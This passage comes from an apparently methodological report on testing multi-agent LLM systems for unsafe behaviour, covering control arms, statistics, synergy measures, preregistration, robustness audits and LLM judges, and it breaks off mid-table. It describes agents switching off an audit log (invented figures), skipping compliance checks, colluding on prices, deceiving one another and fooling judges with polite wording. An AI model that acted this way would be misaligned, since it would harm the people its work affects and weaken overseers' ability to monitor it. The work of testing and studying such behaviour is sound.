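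Zheng and colleagues also ran agents that made just as many calls to the model but wrote only for themselves. About three-quarters of the 0.92 difference appeared in these agents, which had no partner. Without this arm, the whole difference would have looked like an effect of conversation. The remaining 0.23 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.48, so conversation may have added something, but five runs of one arm and eight of the other were too few to tell. The second scenario gave much the same result.

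In research on debate between agents, the natural control is a vote among agents that answer separately. *Debate or Vote* (2025) uses this control. Theory doesn't settle whether debate or voting is better. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one mathematical model in which debate can beat a majority vote and another in which debate, on average, leaves the chance of a correct answer unchanged.

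#### Messages about something else

Receiving messages also makes an agent's input longer and more cluttered, which could change its behaviour whatever the messages contain. To check for this, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) replaces each message with one of similar length that the same sender wrote about a different example. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) replaces the other agents' consensus with irrelevant Wikipedia text. The first method is usually better because the substitute keeps the style and structure of a real message.

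Irrelevant changes can have large effects. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) examines agents that answer multiple-choice questions with and without a message from a helper. It calculates how much accuracy would improve if someone who knew the right answers could choose the better of the two responses to each question. Irrelevant changes, such as reordering the answer options or inserting the helper's message about another question, produced a median of 76% of the gain from real messages. An agent that answers again after any change will, by luck, get some questions right that it first got wrong. According to the paper, this doesn't mean that 76% of the real gain comes from luck and 24% from content, because the two kinds of change affected different questions.

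Unrelated messages can themselves change how agents behave. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested dummy text on agents playing strategic games. With a Qwen model, the text shifted the agent's behaviour by 7.4 points in one direction, but by 8.2 points in the other when the researchers formatted it as a message from the partner. If unrelated messages confuse agents and make their results worse, an experiment with no other control could mistake that harm for a benefit of real messages. Also running the agents separately, without any messages, would reveal the mistake.

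#### Recorded messages

In the replay arm, each agent receives the messages that its counterpart received in an earlier group run. The agent can react to them, but no other agent reacts to it. Any further change under full interaction comes from live exchange. If there is no further change, the sceptical view that another agent's message is only text is correct for that task, and testers can use recordings instead of a live group.

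Researchers need a new recording for every run, because replaying one conversation 200 times mostly teaches them about that conversation rather than what groups usually write. They should also replay the whole conversation. In *Cheap Talk*, communication had a 73.5-point effect on a Granite model over whole games, but when the history was fixed, the agent behaved about the same with or without its partner's latest message. The effect probably built up over many rounds, so testing one message at a time would have missed it.

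Recordings also stop fitting after the agent's first unexpected reply, as described earlier. Some of the gap between replay and full interaction may come from the agent's reaction to this mismatch. A script can reduce the problem when there are few possible moves. For example, in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against fixed strategies as well as against each other.

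### A worked example with invented results

Suppose ten agents maintain a company's software for a simulated week, under a rule against switching off the audit log. Researchers run each arm 200 times and record whether any agent switches off the log. The following numbers are invented.

| Arm | Runs in which an agent switched off the log |
|---|---|
| One agent with the total budget | 12% |
| Ten separate agents | 34% |
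| Ten agents with unrelated messages | 36% |
| Ten agents with replayed messages | 52% |
| Ten agents in full interaction | 70% |

Of the 58-point gap between the first and last arms, contact accounts for 36 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 45. The other 22 points appear among agents with no contact, and could come from dividing the work or from ten agents having ten chances to break the rule. Someone who ran only the first and last arms might attribute all 58 points to interaction.

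The middle arms help explain those 36 points. Unrelated messages added 2 points (interval −7 to 11), which is not good evidence that extra text alone did harm. Messages about the task added another 16 (6 to 26), and live exchange added 18 more (9 to 27). The researchers can conclude that contact roughly doubled the rate, partly through the content of the messages and partly through the agents' responses to one another.

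Cutting all contact between the agents would still leave violations in about a third of runs, so the company also needs to make each agent more reliable on its own. A tester who showed recorded messages to agents would have found some of the problem but underestimated it by 18 points.

If unrelated messages had produced 70%, the likely cause would be long, cluttered inputs, and shortening them might solve the problem. If replayed messages had produced 70%, the company could test later versions against recordings instead of live groups.

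### An experiment with real, neutral and missing messages

Zhu ran a smaller version of this design, in which a team of four agents handled office tasks such as approving a payment. Two specialists and a coordinator produced a recommendation, which Zhu recorded. The fourth agent, the executor, received the recorded recommendation, neutral text in the same format, or no message. It then chose whether to check that the task met the company's conditions before acting, act without checking, or do nothing. Zhu used fixed rules in software, rather than a language model, to determine whether the outcome was a violation.

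Zhu scored each choice in two situations. In one, a required condition, such as an approval, was missing, and acting without checking broke the rules. In the other, all required conditions were met. The table also includes a single agent that made four passes over the task with a matched budget.

| Condition | Broke a rule when a condition was missing | Completed the task when all was in order |
|---|---|---|
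| Real recommendation | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral text | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| No message | 1.0% | 55.9% |
| Single agent | 0.7% | 93.2% |

Compared with neutral text, the content of the recommendation raised the violation rate by 16.4 percentage points. Executors that received no message often did nothing, which breaks no rules but gets no work done (right-hand column), so the result does not show that silence is safer. The single agent was both safe and useful, but it also had different information and no separate adviser, so Zhu does not attribute its advantage to working alone.

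A follow-up on 959 recorded recommendations linked the violations to the coordinator's advice. In the 219 cases where the coordinator had recommended acting without a check, the executor broke a rule 218 times, compared with 21 times when it received neutral text instead. In the 713 cases where the coordinator had recommended the check, the executor never broke a rule, compared with 39 times with neutral text. The messages therefore spread good advice as well as bad. Coordinators running Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended acting without a check, and their messages caused no extra violations. Testing the coordinator alone could therefore have revealed much of the danger.

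Zhu's executor made one choice and received no reply, so the experiment can't measure the effect of live exchange. The tasks were also artificial. In 12 other tasks, Zhu gave the coordinator information that the executor needed, and real messages reduced violations from 10% to zero. The experiment is good evidence that messages can change an executor's actions, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the tasks.

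### What counts as one observation

Each group arm of the invented experiment had 200 runs of ten agents. The confidence intervals were based on 200 observations per arm, not 2,000, because agents in the same run influence one another, as they did in Emergence's towns.

Statisticians measure the cost of such dependence with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of agents in each run and ρ is the correlation between agents in the same run. If agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, ρ is 0. If all the agents in a run behave identically, ρ is 1. Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the number of independent agents that would carry the same information.

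Suppose a study has 5 worlds of 10 agents each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 50 agents provide about as much information as 9 independent agents. Increasing each world to 100 agents would raise that number only to about 10. Splitting the same 500 agents into 50 worlds of 10 would raise it to about 91.

The correlation in a real study may be much lower. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between −0.08 and 0.13, which gave design effects of up to 1.91 for their eight agents. The title of their paper claims that interaction breaks the independence of agents, but their main result, larger average changes in personality scores, isn't evidence for that. Every agent could change more without becoming more like the others in its run. The correlations are more direct evidence about independence, and they were small.

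Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, and a few runs estimate it poorly. The simplest solution is to reduce each run to one number, such as the share of agents that broke a rule, and compare those numbers between arms. Ye and colleagues did this with 30 runs per condition. The runs also have to be separate in practice, unlike those at AISI, where agents found accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. Results from repeated runs of the same task are related too. Zhu had 960 matched comparisons but only 48 tasks, so Zhu calculated the confidence intervals by task.

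#### How many runs are enough

If no run out of n shows a behaviour, the highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a behaviour appears in none of 15 runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is 18%. A behaviour that occurs in 18% of runs would be absent from all 15 about once in 20 times. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a tester needs 299 runs without a case.

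Comparing two arms takes more runs than many studies have. Suppose separate agents break a rule in 10% of runs and interacting agents break it in 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need about 62 runs per arm, or 310 for all five. With 15 runs per arm, they would usually miss it. If the rates were 10% and 20%, they would need about 199 runs per arm. A small study that finds no effect of interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

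### Information that no single agent has

All five arms require the experimenter to control what the agents receive. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) instead looks for statistical signs of coordination in the record of what a group did.

In Riedl's game, each of ten agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. On a web page about the study, Riedl gives the example of a target of 55. The total is 50 if every agent guesses 5 and 60 if every agent guesses 6, so agents that all think alike will swing between those totals forever. They can reach 55 only if they guess differently from one another, for example if five guess 5 and five guess 6.

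#### Synergy

Riedl uses partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory, to measure whether the agents complement one another. Suppose two agents each pick heads or tails at random, and an alarm sounds if their choices differ. Neither choice alone helps predict whether the alarm will sound, but the two together determine it. This information is called synergistic because it exists only in the combination. If the agents always made the same choice and the alarm sounded on heads, either choice would be enough to predict the alarm, and the information would be redundant. If the alarm depended only on the first agent's choice, the information would be unique to that agent.

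The total information that two agents' behaviour gives about an outcome is the sum of a redundant part, two unique parts and a synergistic part. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. But the observable quantities give only three equations for the four parts, so researchers have to choose a definition of redundancy to solve them. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose.

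Riedl's first test takes each pair of agents and measures how much their current guesses jointly predict about their next guesses that neither guess predicts alone. The second test looks at the whole group. If V is the group's error in a round, V′ is its error in the next round, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses, the score is

S = I(V; V′) − [I(X₁; V′) + … + I(X₁₀; V′)],

where I(A; B) is the information that A gives about B. A positive score means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the agents' separate guesses do, even when we add up all their contributions.

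This second test can miss real synergy. Suppose the group's error gives 0.6 bits of information about the next error, and each of the ten guesses gives 0.02 bits. The score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If each guess instead gives the same 0.1 bits, the formula subtracts those 0.1 bits ten times and the score falls to −0.4. Agents that have a lot in common can therefore get a negative score even if they also complement one another.

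#### Comparisons with shuffled data

Short records contain chance patterns that look like information, so a positive score means little by itself. Riedl shuffled each record many times and checked whether the real score was higher than the shuffled scores. One kind of shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which kept the group's total but removed any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing low.

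The other kind rearranges the rounds. According to the main text, this breaks the alignment between agents while keeping each agent's own pattern. But the appendix describes moving all the agents' guesses together in blocks, which would keep each round's guesses aligned. If the real score beat this comparison, that would show that the order of rounds matters. The order could matter even without coordination, because every agent reacts to the same "too high" or "too low" feedback.

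Riedl therefore also compared the groups with simple programs that always guess the middle of the remaining range. These programs all respond to the same feedback but don't adapt to one another, so they are a better check for coordination than shuffled data.

#### Three prompts

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and "complement the group". Agents given the third prompt were therefore partly following an instruction when their guesses complemented each other, which weakens the case for calling that behavior emergent.

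The three prompts led to similar success rates. On the whole-group test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% we would expect from luck alone. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect.) Yet when Riedl pooled all the groups, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Both results can be right if most groups have a slight effect in the same direction, but a slight bias in the method would also add up across 600 groups. A tester with only one group to assess could conclude almost nothing from this test.

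The pairwise test found synergy in more groups, 37% with the plain prompt and 44% with personas, but only 18% when the prompt also told agents to think about one another. Another measure, how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, was close to zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the third. However, three agents' guesses predicted hardly more than those of the best pair among them. The third prompt seems to have made the agents better aligned, with little sign of complex synergy.

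The choice of baseline could also reverse the result. In one check, Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and repeated the pairwise test. With each agent's trend over time removed, the first two prompts showed synergy (p = 0.0004 and 0.000003) and the third did not (p = 0.99). In the comparison with the simple programs, only the third showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably considers the second comparison stricter, but anyone who ran only one would have missed this disagreement.

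#### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt. The last two columns show whether the pooled results were significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Success with plain prompt / personas / thinking about others | Pairwise test | Whole-group test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | Yes | Yes |
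| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | Yes | No |
| Qwen3 | 51% / 71% / 58% | Yes | Yes |

The two tests disagreed for Llama 8B and Gemini. For Gemini, two versions of the whole-group test also disagreed, because a version that corrected for bias found synergy with the second and third prompts. Llama 8B passed the pairwise test although its groups nearly always failed at the game, so agents can have synergy without it helping them succeed. Comparisons with Qwen3 need some caution because its agents got stuck in endless reasoning about one another, and Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

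#### What the measure leaves out

A high score is not evidence of harm, because agents working together to stop a fraud could have the same score as agents working together to commit one. A high score also does not show that the agents intend to coordinate. Riedl warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also arises in very simple systems.

A low score isn't evidence of safety either, so a safety test still has to measure the harm directly. If ten sellers fix the same high price, each one's price reveals the others', so the information is redundant and there may be no synergy. The same is true of ten copies of a model that all make the same dangerous mistake.

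The measure is also hard to apply to agents that do more than guess numbers. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources, so the first test looks only at pairs. For agents that write code or emails, researchers would have to turn each message into a number, and the result could depend on how they did it.

The control arms could help check the synergy measure. Researchers could give ten agents the "too high" and "too low" feedback from another group's game, so that their guesses no longer affected one another. If the synergy scores stayed as high as in a live group, they would reflect shared feedback rather than coordination.

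### Choosing the question before the run

Group experiments produce so much data that a researcher can nearly always find something striking in it. If interaction has no effect and they check 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The same calculation explains why ten harmless agents looked like a dangerous group in the earlier example.

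The remedy is preregistration, which means publishing a dated copy of the plan before the experiment starts. The plan should include the hypothesis, the main outcome, the arms, the number of runs and what to do with runs that crash. It should also state what result would count against the hypothesis. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) gives a good example of such a rule for a control condition in a study of agents that learn to communicate. The control would count as showing the effect only if, among other requirements, at least four of five training runs went in the predicted direction and the average was at least 50% as large as in the original condition. An average below 20% would count towards finding no evidence. The researchers fixed the rule before they looked at the control's results, so they couldn't move the threshold afterwards.

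Without a public plan, readers can't check whether researchers chose their main outcome before seeing the results. Zheng and colleagues measured personality scores, conformity and consistency of wording, and only the personality scores met their criteria in both scenarios. They named those scores as the main outcome and acknowledge that they had not preregistered this choice. They may well have made it beforehand, but readers can't rule out that another measure would have become the main outcome if its results had been stronger.

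Researchers can set aside half of the runs before anyone looks at them, then use those runs to test what they find in the other half. They have to split the data by run, because splitting it by agent would put agents that influenced one another in both halves, and the reserved half would then tend to confirm whatever the other half suggested.

New runs of the same tasks may not be enough either, since a pattern may appear only in those tasks. Zhu kept 60 of 100 tasks private for the main test, but designed the follow-up on direct recommendations after seeing results from those 60, and therefore labels it exploratory. To confirm the follow-up's finding, Zhu would need to predict how much more often executors break the rules when the coordinator tells them to skip the check, and then test that prediction on tasks not used in the first study.

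## Whether a result survives changes of wording, model and judge

With the right control arms, researchers can establish that contact between agents changed their behaviour in one experiment. The result may still depend on details such as whether the instructions were in sentences or bullet points, which company's model the agents ran on, or who scored the transcripts. In a robustness audit, researchers repeat the experiment while changing details that should not matter, and check whether the result holds.

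### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bullet list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

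In a fuller study by the same researchers, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents running GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% of the time with the bullet list. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is 62 to 88 percentage points, so chance can't explain it. Someone who had tested only one version could have concluded that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate reliably or that they usually don't, depending on the version.

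Ye and colleagues' earlier paper reports different gaps for other models: 76 points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. The fuller study reports a gap of 7.7 points for DeepSeek, perhaps because it uses the largest gap between any two of the three formats. It also varies whether the game is described in neutral, moral or risk-related terms, and how the agents see the history of their moves.

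| Largest gap in cooperation (percentage points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Asterisks mark gaps that are not statistically significant. Gemini's 13.8-point gap is not significant although GPT-5.2's 6.2-point gap is, presumably because Gemini's behaviour varied more from run to run. Gemini may well be more sensitive than GPT-5.2 to the format of the history, but 30 runs were too few to tell. Chance probably accounts for part of the smallest gaps, because each is the largest of several comparisons.

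It isn't clear why the format of the persona matters so much. A goal may affect the agents more when it is on its own line than when it is in the middle of a paragraph. The effect could also be an artifact of the software, which recorded a defection when an agent's reply was unreadable twice in a row. A format that led to more garbled replies would therefore make the agents look less cooperative. The researchers logged the unreadable replies, so anyone with their data can check this.

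#### Alone and in pairs

A single-agent test would have revealed the problem. When GPT-5.2 played against a script that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. Against that script, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so 2 points is the largest possible gap, and the agent must have defected almost every time with the table and cooperated almost every time with the prose.

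The size of the effect changed when models played another live agent instead of a scripted opponent. Switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The effect also grew by 46 points for Claude and 29 for Gemini, but shrank by 9 for DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction can amplify or weaken an agent's sensitivity to wording. This is plausible, since one defection between live agents can provoke another.

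However, the comparison changes more than the opponent. In the live games both players received the new persona, while in the scripted games only one did. The moves in three of the four scripts also did not depend on what the agent did. A fairer test would change the persona of only one live agent and compare the result with games against the fourth script, tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

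### An echo chamber

The researchers' other test was a simulated social network. A hundred agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation spent 15 rounds posting, reposting, replying or doing nothing, and each saw only its neighbours' posts. The researchers mainly measured how often agents interacted with others on their own side.

Whether an "echo chamber" appeared, in the sense that most interactions stayed within a group, depended on the starting network. With GPT-5.2, 46% of interactions were within a group when neighbours' opinions had little in common, and 54% when the researchers made neighbours slightly more alike. Ye and colleagues don't count this against the simulation, because real social networks also differ in how alike neighbours are, but it does limit the conclusion to networks of a certain kind.

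The researchers also changed who held the best-connected positions. When supporters of regulation held them, 76% of interactions were within a group, compared with 69% when opponents did. Both figures are far above the 54% from another network that started with about the same similarity between neighbours. The researchers don't explain this difference. Networks can apparently behave quite differently even when they match on the property a researcher measures.

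The format of the persona mattered here too, mainly by changing which targets the agents chose. In the fuller study, when GPT-5.2 agents had their persona in prose rather than bullets, they chose the same type of action in 99.7% of matched decisions but the same target in only 55.1%. They interacted with the other side about 5 percentage points more often with prose than with bullets. A tester who logged only whether agents posted, replied or reposted would have seen almost no change.

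The two papers report different results about which other settings matter for GPT-5.2. In the earlier one, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the later one, how often agents were active mattered, but not how many posts they saw. The set-ups may have differed, but audits are experiments too, and their results also need repeating.

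### What to vary

Ye and colleagues drew up a taxonomy, TRAILS, to help researchers choose what to change. It covers the agent, the interaction between agents and the system as a whole, and separately how the text presents all of this to the model. The last column below applies their categories to tests of AI agents.

| Level | Examples from Ye and colleagues | A possible change in a safety test |
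|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model, randomness of its output, goals, length of memory | Run a coding team on another company's model |
| Interaction | Turn order, available actions, who sees what | Let agents write to one colleague at a time instead of to everyone |
| System | Network structure, number and mix of agents | Double the size of the team |
| Presentation | Prose or bullets, order of instructions, names, format of the history | Call the agents "Agent A" and "Agent B" instead of Alice and Bob |

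Before running the audit, researchers should state their claim, decide which changes are relevant to it, and write down what result would preserve it. They then reach one of four verdicts. A claim is robust if it survives the changes, and scope-limited if it holds only under some relevant conditions, as with the echo chamber. It is implementation-sensitive if it depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as bullet points. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive. Researchers can't test every possible change, so Ye and colleagues advise starting with those most likely to produce the claimed effect on their own.

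### Simulated people and real agents

Ye and colleagues direct their warning at researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people. Describing people in a list presumably doesn't make them betray one another, so a simulation in which it does is poor evidence about human cooperation.

A safety test studies the agents themselves. If a bullet list in the prompt turns GPT-5.2 agents from cooperators into defectors, that is a fact about GPT-5.2 and may be the test's most important result. An engineer who tidied up a prompt could change how a whole group of agents behaves without realising it. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, a couple of sentences in a prompt similarly led to much higher prices.

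Much of the advice still applies. Testers should treat the run as the unit of analysis, try several models, and claim no more than they have checked. But they don't need to show that the agents resemble people, and they shouldn't treat differences in wording as noise to average away. The average of 98% and 23% is about 61%, which describes neither version of the persona. An operator needs to know both figures and which wording produced each.

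### A safety instruction in 16 languages

Companies often test agents in English and deploy them in other languages. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages to see whether a safety instruction affects a group of agents the same way in each language. In the simulations, ten agents live in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, events escalate from social friction to sexual coercion and the punishment of those who resist. Some of the agents are given the safety instruction, which is to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people.

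Fukui scored each run with a "collective pathology" index. The index puts three measures on a common scale, then adds the share of utterances that contain private thoughts to the share with sexual content and subtracts the share with protective language. Software detected sexual and protective content by keyword.

The first study varied how many of the ten agents received the instruction, testing five numbers from none to all ten. It ran each 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, for 150 runs in total. In English, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations, a very large improvement. In Japanese, it raised the index by 0.77 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui calls this "alignment backfire".

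A further 1,174 runs covered all 16 languages. The instruction lowered the index in eight languages and raised it or had no clear effect in the other eight. In a smaller study of three model families, the English benefit appeared in all three, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model.

This is a good reason not to rely on English tests alone. It is weaker evidence that the instruction made Japanese groups more harmful, because other measures in the same study suggest the opposite. When the scenario reached forced intimacy, Japanese groups in which every agent had the instruction had a 74% refusal rate, compared with 37% for the equivalent English groups. When the authority figure later imposed silence, the Japanese refusal rate was 74% with the instruction and 52% without it.

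Fukui argues that the Japanese refusals were mostly vague appeals to harmony, such as "let us all protect each other", which left the coercion unchallenged. This may be right, but the index doesn't measure it. An agent that names a sexual act to object to it could raise the score for sexual content, and thinking privately about a frightening situation harms nobody.

Fukui says in one place that the safety instruction was in English in every condition, and in another that it was translated with the other materials. If it stayed in English, the Japanese agents had to work in two languages at once, which could have caused some of the difference. Fukui had not predicted the reversal or preregistered the first study, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered. Fukui did preregister the later studies, so they are better evidence that the instruction's effect varies by language.

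### Models and versions

A claim about "LLM agents" needs evidence from several model families. To replicate a result properly, researchers should give each model the same tasks and control arms, with enough runs to estimate the effect in each, and then compare the effects directly. A result that is significant in one model and not in another does not establish that the two models differ, as the figures for Gemini and GPT-5.2 show.

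Four models are also a small sample. If an effect appears in three of four randomly chosen models, the true share of models with the effect could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%. The models tested aren't a random sample, because researchers tend to pick well-known ones, and developers train many of these on similar text. Reporting the effect for each model is usually more informative than saying that it "generalises".

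The name of a model family isn't precise enough either. The fuller study by Ye and colleagues has a column for DeepSeek, but the prisoner's dilemma results come from DeepSeek V3.2 and the echo chamber results from V4 Flash, so a difference between the two experiments could be due to the change of version. Researchers should record the exact version and settings, and run replications while the model is still available. For example, nobody can now rerun the internal OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

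Results stay valid for different lengths of time. The ethics gap that Shen and colleagues found with Opus 4.1 had mostly disappeared in a model released three months later, but high prices between agents persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Deceptive negotiation seemed to disappear in one Claude model and returned in a later one. An old result is therefore a good reason to test a new version for the same problem, but poor evidence about whether the new version has it.

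Developers release models faster than researchers publish studies of them. When Ye and colleagues published their fuller study of GPT-5.2 in October 2026, AISI had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The most useful part of such a study for a developer may be the test itself, which the developer can repeat on each new release.

### What the score measures

A result can survive every change of wording and model and still be wrong about what the agents did, if the scoring is wrong in the same way each time.

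#### LLM judges

Language models are convenient judges because they can read thousands of transcripts, but an agent's words can be much more careful than its actions. Suppose one seller writes that it takes competition law seriously and hopes for a "stable, responsible market", then keeps its price at the cartel's $20. Another writes "let's bury them" and cuts its price to $12. A judge that reads only the messages might prefer the first seller, although its customers pay $8 more.

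Similarly, in Fukui's English runs, agents with the safety instruction opposed the coercion in principle, but their refusal rate fell to 2% late in the scenario, when they had to make concrete decisions. A judge that credited statements of principle would have rated them too highly.

This kind of error does the most damage when it affects one arm more than another. Suppose agents break a rule in 20% of runs whether or not they interact. A judge catches 90% of the violations by separate agents but only 60% of those by groups, because agents write more diplomatically to colleagues. The measured rates would be 18% for separate agents and 12% for groups, so interaction would seem to make the agents safer. More runs would make the researchers more confident in this wrong conclusion.

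Testers can check whether a judge is swayed by tone by editing transcripts, first making the language more or less polite while keeping the actions the same, then changing the actions while keeping the language the same. A good judge's scores should change only in the second case. Where possible, it is better still to do without a judge and check what happened to the system, such as which files an agent deleted or what price it charged. When a judge is necessary, using more than one model helps, since a judge from the same family as the agents may share their blind spots. In the Hugging Face investigation, AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

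#### Agreement with people

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that people give similar scores. If the people don't know which arm a transcript came from, they can't favour the result the researchers expect, so their agreement is good evidence that the scores aren't just a quirk of the judge. In the study by Shen and colleagues, for example, people also rated the teams as less ethical, though by a smaller margin than the judge did.

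Agreement between an LLM judge and human judges doesn't show that either is correct. Polite language can mislead people too, especially if they see only the messages the LLM judge sees. Some researchers argue that LLM judges are as good as human ones. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reply that this is an argument against using human judges. They are writing about whether simulated people seem believable, which untrained people judge poorly. Experts who can see an agent's actions as well as its messages should do better.

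The rate of agreement can also mislead when violations are rare. Suppose people find violations in 5 of 100 transcripts and the judge finds none. They agree on 95% of the transcripts, although the judge has missed every violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Since a judge that always answers "safe" would agree with these people 95% of the time by chance, κ here is 0.

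A high kappa supports only the judgement that people checked. Fukui reports a kappa above 0.85 between the software's keyword counts and manual coding of 200 utterances. This suggests that the software was good at detecting the three kinds of content, but it doesn't show that adding two of them and subtracting the third measures how badly a group is behaving.

#### Collusion and deception

Words such as "collusion" and "deception" imply an intention, which nobody can observe directly. If the researchers don't define these words, each judge must supply its own definition, and two studies may use one word for different things. Defining them in terms of acts makes the results easier to check and compare.

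A tester might count sellers as colluding only if prices stay at least 20% above the competitive level for 50 periods and the sellers either agreed on prices in writing or retaliate when the tester forces one of them to charge less. A tester interested in what agents are inclined to do should separately record price agreements that nobody kept.

The tester might count a statement to another agent as deception if it contradicts information the speaker had already seen, on a matter that affects the other agent's decision. An agent in Emergence's town that claimed to have run out of credits just after reading that it had 40 left would meet this definition, but an agent that had never checked its balance would not. The definition misses agents that mislead others with carefully chosen true statements, so a count based on it is a lower limit on deception in the ordinary sense.

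Other researchers may prefer different definitions, but they can apply theirs to the same logs and see whether the conclusion changes.

#### Resemblance and mechanism

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. In 15 of them, the only validation was subjective, such as asking people or another model whether the agents seemed believable, or pointing out a similarity to a known social pattern. Most of the studies relied on a single run.

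More rigorous validation often checked the wrong thing. Researchers build simulated social networks mainly to learn how a change in the platform, such as a new algorithm for ranking posts, would affect users. To validate them, they often compare the agents' posts with real posts. But agents could write convincing posts and still respond to one another quite differently from people, and the algorithm's effect depends on those responses. In one of the studies, agents voting on comments followed the crowd more strongly than people do. Such a simulation could correctly predict the direction of an effect but exaggerate its size.

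A safety test set in a simulated office may have realistic emails, job titles and deadlines, but if an agent can't lock a colleague out of a shared system, the test reveals little about whether agents would retaliate that way. To test a claim about retaliation, researchers need to reproduce the conditions that would lead to it, including a reason for conflict and a way to retaliate. The style of the emails matters mainly if it changes how the agents behave, for example by making them suspect they are being tested.

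In the peer-reviewed version of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg add that models are trained on the scientific literature, so agents that show a famous social effect may be reproducing it from their training data rather than through interaction. For a safety test, behaviour learned this way is still the agent's behaviour. But an agent that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may give the textbook answer there and behave differently in a business dispute with the same incentives. Testers can check for this by changing the story while keeping the payoffs the same.

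### An audit plan for the audit log

In the invented experiment described earlier, at least one of ten agents switched off a company's audit log in 34% of runs when the agents worked separately and in 70% when they interacted. Suppose the researchers want to claim that interaction raises this rate by at least 10 percentage points. They choose 10 because a smaller increase wouldn't change what the company does.

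The researchers first test the scoring, which needs no judge because the outcome is a setting in the software. They script an agent to switch off the log in various ways, including one where it switches the log back on a minute later, and confirm that the scoring catches every case. This tests the simulation as an instrument, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates from testing the finding it produced.

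Next, they repeat the original set-up with 120 new runs in each arm. If the rates are about the same as before, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of contact will extend about 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

Then they vary the presentation. The rule about the log appears in a sentence or a bullet list, and before or after the description of the task. The agents have numbers or human names, and they see their message history as plain text or as structured data. This gives 16 combinations. The researchers choose a combination at random for each run, keeping the number of runs per combination balanced, instead of running a separate experiment for each change. They do this with models from four companies, using 240 runs per arm for each model.

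Each of these runs helps to test all four changes. For each model, each arm has 120 runs with the bullet list and 120 with the sentence, and the other changes are split the same way. The plan takes 2,160 runs, with 240 to repeat the original and 1,920 for the variations. A team that can't do this many runs should drop some of the changes or models and narrow its claim, because doing fewer runs per comparison would leave it unable to tell whether any of the changes mattered.

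The researchers decide in advance how to interpret the confidence intervals for the effect of contact:

| Result | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|
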